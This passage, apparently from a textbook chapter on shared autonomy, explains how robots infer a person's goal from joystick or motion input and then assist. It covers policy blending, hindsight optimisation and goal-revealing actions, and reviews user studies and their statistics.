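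Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm whose hand is at (0, 0). As before, the cup is at (2, 1.5) and the box is at (6, 0). The robot gives each a 50% probability of being the person's goal. The table shows how much closer a very short move brings the hand to each object, per unit of movement.

| Move | If the goal is the cup | If the goal is the box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
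| Straight towards the cup | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Straight towards the box | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Midway between the two directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A robot that waits for 80% certainty does nothing yet, but one that moves midway between the two directions gains 0.95 whichever object the person wants, so it can start helping before it has any evidence. Hedging works here because the two objects are only 37 degrees apart as seen from the hand. If they were on opposite sides of it, moving towards one would mean moving away from the other, and the robot might as well wait. Hedging also gains little when one guess is nearly always right, and it added only a little safety in the intersection simulations of Jain and colleagues.

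Dragan and Srinivasa call the mixture of commands *policy blending*:

command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the robot's confidence. If confidence is the gap between the two probabilities, the robot contributes nothing at 50–50 and 60% of the command at 80–20. Many older forms of assistance fit this formula, from steering a person away from obstacles to taking over the final grasp.

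However, the robot's half of the blend aims at a single goal, so it can't use a move that suits both goals. Averaging two good commands can also produce a bad one. If the person steers left around a jug and the robot steers right, an equal blend drives the hand into the jug. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, count these as the two main drawbacks of blending.

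### When eager help pays off

The eight students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study steered the arm with two versions of blending. In both, confidence rose from 0 at a set distance from the predicted object to 1 at the object. The timid version gave the robot more weight as confidence rose but never full control. The aggressive version gave the robot control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

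Half of the tasks had a target within easy reach, and half had one at the limit of what the interface allowed. In half of the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. In the other half, the robot assumed that the student wanted the object nearest their hand, which was wrong until the hand was closer to the target than to any other object.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard reaches took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, and aggressive help added 19.4 seconds compared with timid help (all p ≤ 0.001). The delay from aggressive help came from the trials where the robot predicted wrongly. When the robot was right, aggressive help was faster than timid help for every student on hard reaches, and about equal on easy ones.

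The 19.4-second penalty is the average for a robot that is wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help is faster overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time. To break even at that rate, a wrong intervention must lose about five times as much time as a correct one saves. Together with the 19.4-second average, this implies that aggressive help saves roughly 9 seconds when the robot is right and loses 48 when it is wrong. The estimate comes from eight people and an even mix of easy and hard reaches, so the threshold could be very different for another task.

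The students mostly preferred the faster version (r = 0.66). But on easy tasks, some preferred the timid version even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

### Hindsight optimisation

Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is harder than it sounds, because the robot's belief will change as the person acts. Planning with a hidden quantity such as the goal is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. If b(g) is the probability of goal g, the lowest achievable cost is

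V*(b) = min over policies of Σ b(g) × E[total cost | g]

A single policy has to work for every goal and account for every belief the robot might hold later. Computing such a policy is generally intractable for an arm with continuous positions and commands.

The problem is much easier when the robot knows the goal. Let V_g(x) be the lowest cost of finishing from position x if the goal is g. *Hindsight optimisation* swaps the minimum and the average:

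V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) V_g(x)

The robot sees the person's command u and picks the action a with the lowest value of

Q_HS(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

where Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and acting as well as possible for goal g afterwards. In effect, the robot assumes that it will learn the goal immediately after its next action.

That assumption is optimistic, so V_HS can never exceed the true minimum V*. In the table scene, with path length as the cost, V_HS at the start is (2.5 + 6) / 2 = 4.25. A robot that received no more clues would do best to try the cup and then, if necessary, the box, with an average path length of 4.64. The true minimum lies between 4.25 and 4.64, so the error from swapping is small here.

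To compute Q_g, the robot also needs a forecast of the person's future commands. Javdani and colleagues assume that the person will stop steering and the robot will finish alone. The assumption is false, but it often gives an exact formula for the cost, which mistakes in the model of the person can't affect. The robot then moves in the direction that reduces the expected cost fastest. If the cost is distance, this direction is the sum of the unit vectors towards the goals, each weighted by that goal's probability. The length of the sum also determines how strongly the robot helps. When the two goals are equally likely, the length is 0.95 in the table scene and zero if the objects are on opposite sides of the hand.

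If the person gives no command and the belief stays at 50–50, the hand moves about 2.1 units closer to both objects. It stops on the line between them, 0.4 units from the cup, because the two directions cancel there. If the cost were squared distance, the hand would instead go to the midpoint between the objects, (4, 0.75). The same belief can therefore lead to quite different help, depending on the cost function.

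In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues used a cost function that is constant far from a grasp position and, close to it, decreases as the robot approaches. The robot therefore helps less near the object and lets the person adjust the grasp. The function is simple enough for the robot to update its belief and its assistance 50 times a second.

Because the robot assumes it is about to learn the goal, it never acts to find out what the goal is. Javdani and colleagues argue that this does little harm in shared control, since the person keeps giving commands anyway, and that a robot that moved the arm just to test the person might frustrate them.

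### Tests with a shared arm

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in two studies. In the simpler one, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation they finished faster (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021).

Participants did not prefer hindsight optimisation, although it was faster. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), with 4 as neutral, their average rating was 2.9. This lean towards blending was not statistically significant, but participants felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One said that hindsight optimisation still seemed to have "a mind of its own".

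In the second study, which was closer to a real need, people steered an assistive arm holding a fork to spear one of three pieces of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so they had to switch between three modes to position and turn the fork. They also tried steering without the robot's help and using a fully autonomous robot that chose the food itself. Of the 23 people recruited, 22 completed the tasks.

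Blending assisted only 31% of the time and started helping after 29.4 seconds on average, while the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds with hindsight optimisation. The most tedious part was turning the fork to point downwards. Every piece of food required this, so the robot could do it without knowing which piece the person wanted. Most people had already turned the fork themselves by the time blending began to help.

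Hindsight optimisation was faster than blending (p < 0.001) and led to more successful attempts, though this second difference was barely significant (p = 0.0498). This time participants also ranked it above blending (p = 0.006), but not significantly above steering alone, even though it was much faster. Full autonomy was the fastest, but some people disliked having no say in what they ate.

The 31% figure depends on how the blending system measured confidence as well as on how hard the goals were to tell apart. The system used distance to the nearest target, as in the 2012 study, and the fork started far from the plate. A system that used the posterior might have begun to help earlier, but it would still have had to wait for evidence before turning the fork, whereas hindsight optimisation did not.

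### Working beside a person

A robot with its own tasks can use the same belief to stay out of the person's way. In a third study by Javdani and colleagues, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and they could not both work on the same box at once. The robot either followed a fixed order, committed to a box once it was at least 50% sure of the person's choice, or used hindsight optimisation to favour boxes the person was unlikely to need. The researchers analysed the results of 26 of the 28 people they recruited. They counted a collision when the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's.

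| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot's working time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The robot using hindsight optimisation avoided collisions because it kept tracking the person, while the predict-then-act robot stopped tracking them once it had chosen a box. Hindsight optimisation was also the slowest method, partly because the other two used a motion planner that produced faster movements. People gave lower ratings after trials with a collision, but the method had no further effect on their ratings.

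In an online study with 196 participants, Liu and colleagues tested whether goal inference is useful. Participants clicked on the task they wanted to do next, and their avatar moved there while a virtual robot did other tasks. Some tasks required both the person and the robot. The *fixed* robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible, the *reactive* robot replanned after the person finished each task, and the *predictive* robot replanned as soon as its best guess about the person's destination changed. For half the participants, the predictive robot inferred the destination from the avatar's motion, and for the other half, the program gave it the destination.

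A reactive robot, which replanned after each task, saved 0.52 seconds per trial over one with a fixed plan. Inferring the destination in advance saved another 0.47 seconds, and knowing it saved 0.69. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot that inferred goals 0.91 points higher than the reactive one, and the robot that knew them 1.44 points higher.

The inferring robot guessed wrong 27% of the time, and up to 41% in some layouts, but it still helped. A wrong guess did little harm because it usually sent the robot to another task that somebody had to do anyway. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, a wrong guess pulled the arm away from what the person was reaching for. The error rates in the two studies measure different things, but they suggest that a robot should be more certain of a person's goal before it takes over an arm they are controlling than before it chooses its own next task.

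In Liu and colleagues' study, the program controlled how the avatar moved, not the participants. It sent the avatar along a curve that first veered to one side, so that the robot would make some mistakes. The 27% therefore applies to that curve rather than to human movement. The robot's help also could not change the motion from which it inferred the goal.

### When help changes the evidence

When a person and a robot share control of an arm, the robot's help changes the evidence about the person's goal. This happens even if the robot counts only the person's commands and ignores its own movements, because the commands depend on the help. Participants in the grasping study told Javdani and colleagues that they had to compensate for what the robot was doing.

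Suppose the robot's list now includes the pen at (4, −3) along with the cup and the box. The person wants the box, but the robot is moving the hand towards the cup by (0.8, 0.6) per step. The person pushes by (0.2, −0.6) to turn the combined motion towards the box. Taken alone, that push points much more towards the pen than towards the box. The table shows the posterior after this push, assuming equal priors, β = 5 and a reward that depends only on the direction of movement.

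| Goal | Push alone | Push and robot's motion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.3% | 21% |
| Box | 7% | 58% |
| Pen | 92% | 21% |

A robot that assumes the person chose the push without regard to its help becomes fairly sure of the wrong goal. If the person was taking that help into account, the robot should score the combined motion instead. But it would then also treat no push as approval, so a person who was slow to react would seem to agree with every move the robot made.

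People differ in how much their input reveals about what they want. One participant in the grasping study never pushed along one axis in any of three trials with hindsight optimisation, because the robot was already moving that way. In the feeding study, eight of the 22 people used the method without ever switching modes. These people probably left out input because they agreed with what the robot was doing. But some of the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study followed the aggressive robot's movement without realising that they had lost control, so their movement was weak evidence of what they wanted.

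Helping with the wrong goal can also give a robot clear evidence of its mistake. When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could detect this by comparing the person's motion with its own plan. To make full use of such reactions, a robot needs a model of how people respond to help. Javdani and colleagues note that an existing model in which people adapt is computationally intractable for continuous movements.

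### Actions that make the goal easier to read

A robot can also use its influence on the person to learn more. In the table scene, with β = 5, a push straight towards the box from the starting position favours the box over the cup by only 2.7 to one, because the two lie in similar directions. From a point on the line between them, where they lie in opposite directions, a push towards the box favours it by about 22,000 to one. Hindsight optimisation happens to bring the hand to such a point, but it assigns no value to the information gained there.

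Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, do give credit for it. They look for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For a state s, they add up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_g(a | s), π_g′(a | s))

Here π_g(a | s) is the probability of action a for a person with goal g, and D measures the difference between two distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

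In one cooking example, a person and a robot take turns preparing either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients, which is useful whichever dish they are making, and leaves the person to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan. The robot can then tell from the person's choice which dish it is.

To find such moves, the robot looks four turns ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each turn. It scores each sequence of actions by how many recipes it would suit and by how much it would change the robot's belief, giving the second score ten times as much weight. The rule as printed minimises the sum of the two scores, but a good action should suit many recipes, so at least the first score's sign must be reversed in practice.

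Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many extra steps the pair needed.

| Robot's method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian inference without seeking information | 11.0 |

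The robot kept making some wrong guesses until about the middle of the meal, but it wasted less than one step. Its actions suited several recipes, so they were often useful even when its guess was wrong. Using only one of the two scores gave worse results on every measure.

The simulated cooks followed valid recipes, never changed their minds and took turns with the robot. The physical robot was tested on two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook. The method needed one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. Ghose and colleagues also report that a robot playing hide-and-seek caught its opponent sooner when it steered them towards decision points. Neither test measured whether people would mind a robot that leaves them the choices that reveal their goals.

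### Training the belief and the help together

For most systems, designers first build the goal inference and then decide how to use its results. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) train the two together. Their system, BRACE, blends the person's command with that of an expert program. A neural network sets the blending weight from the current state, nearby obstacles and the full set of goal probabilities. Training adjusts both the network and the parameters of the goal inference based on the outcomes of the blended commands.

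The inference starts from a noisily rational model, which the researchers fitted to 1,968 recorded cursor movements. On another 194 movements, it identified the goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half. The later joint training can improve the robot's assistance, but it rewards beliefs for being useful rather than accurate. As a result, when the robot assigns a goal a probability of 80%, it may no longer be right 80% of the time.

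Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to one of several targets, with 72 trials for each kind of assistance.

| Assistance | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Participant sets the blending weight | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| Learned help without an explicit belief about goals | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| Expert intervenes only when its action seems better | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
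| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The 36.3% improvement over no assistance given in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is 26 percentage points. In a simulated pick-and-place task with three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% and 68% for the two other automatic methods.

These comparisons favour BRACE as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of joint training because the other systems differ from BRACE in several ways. In a more direct comparison, Farhadi and colleagues report that BRACE was 23% faster than sequential approaches when the goal was very uncertain. Participants rated BRACE highly, which the researchers attribute largely to a display of the inferred goal and the current level of help.

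Farhadi and colleagues also claim to prove that the best level of assistance always falls as the goal becomes more uncertain. This seems to contradict hindsight optimisation, which can help at almost full strength when two goals are equally likely. One reason is that BRACE controls only how much weight the expert's command gets, so it can't choose a direction that suits both goals.

But even for BRACE, their assumptions don't imply that a robot should help more as it becomes less uncertain. They give the example of a person reaching for either a large glass or a small pill bottle. Suppose the best blending weight is 0.1 for the glass and 0.9 for the bottle, and the loss grows with the square of the error. When the two goals are equally likely, the best weight is 0.5. If the robot becomes certain that the person wants the glass, the best weight falls to 0.1, so the robot should help less.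 In the cursor study, the average weight rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 as the goal became clearer, which may be sensible for that task but isn't a general law.
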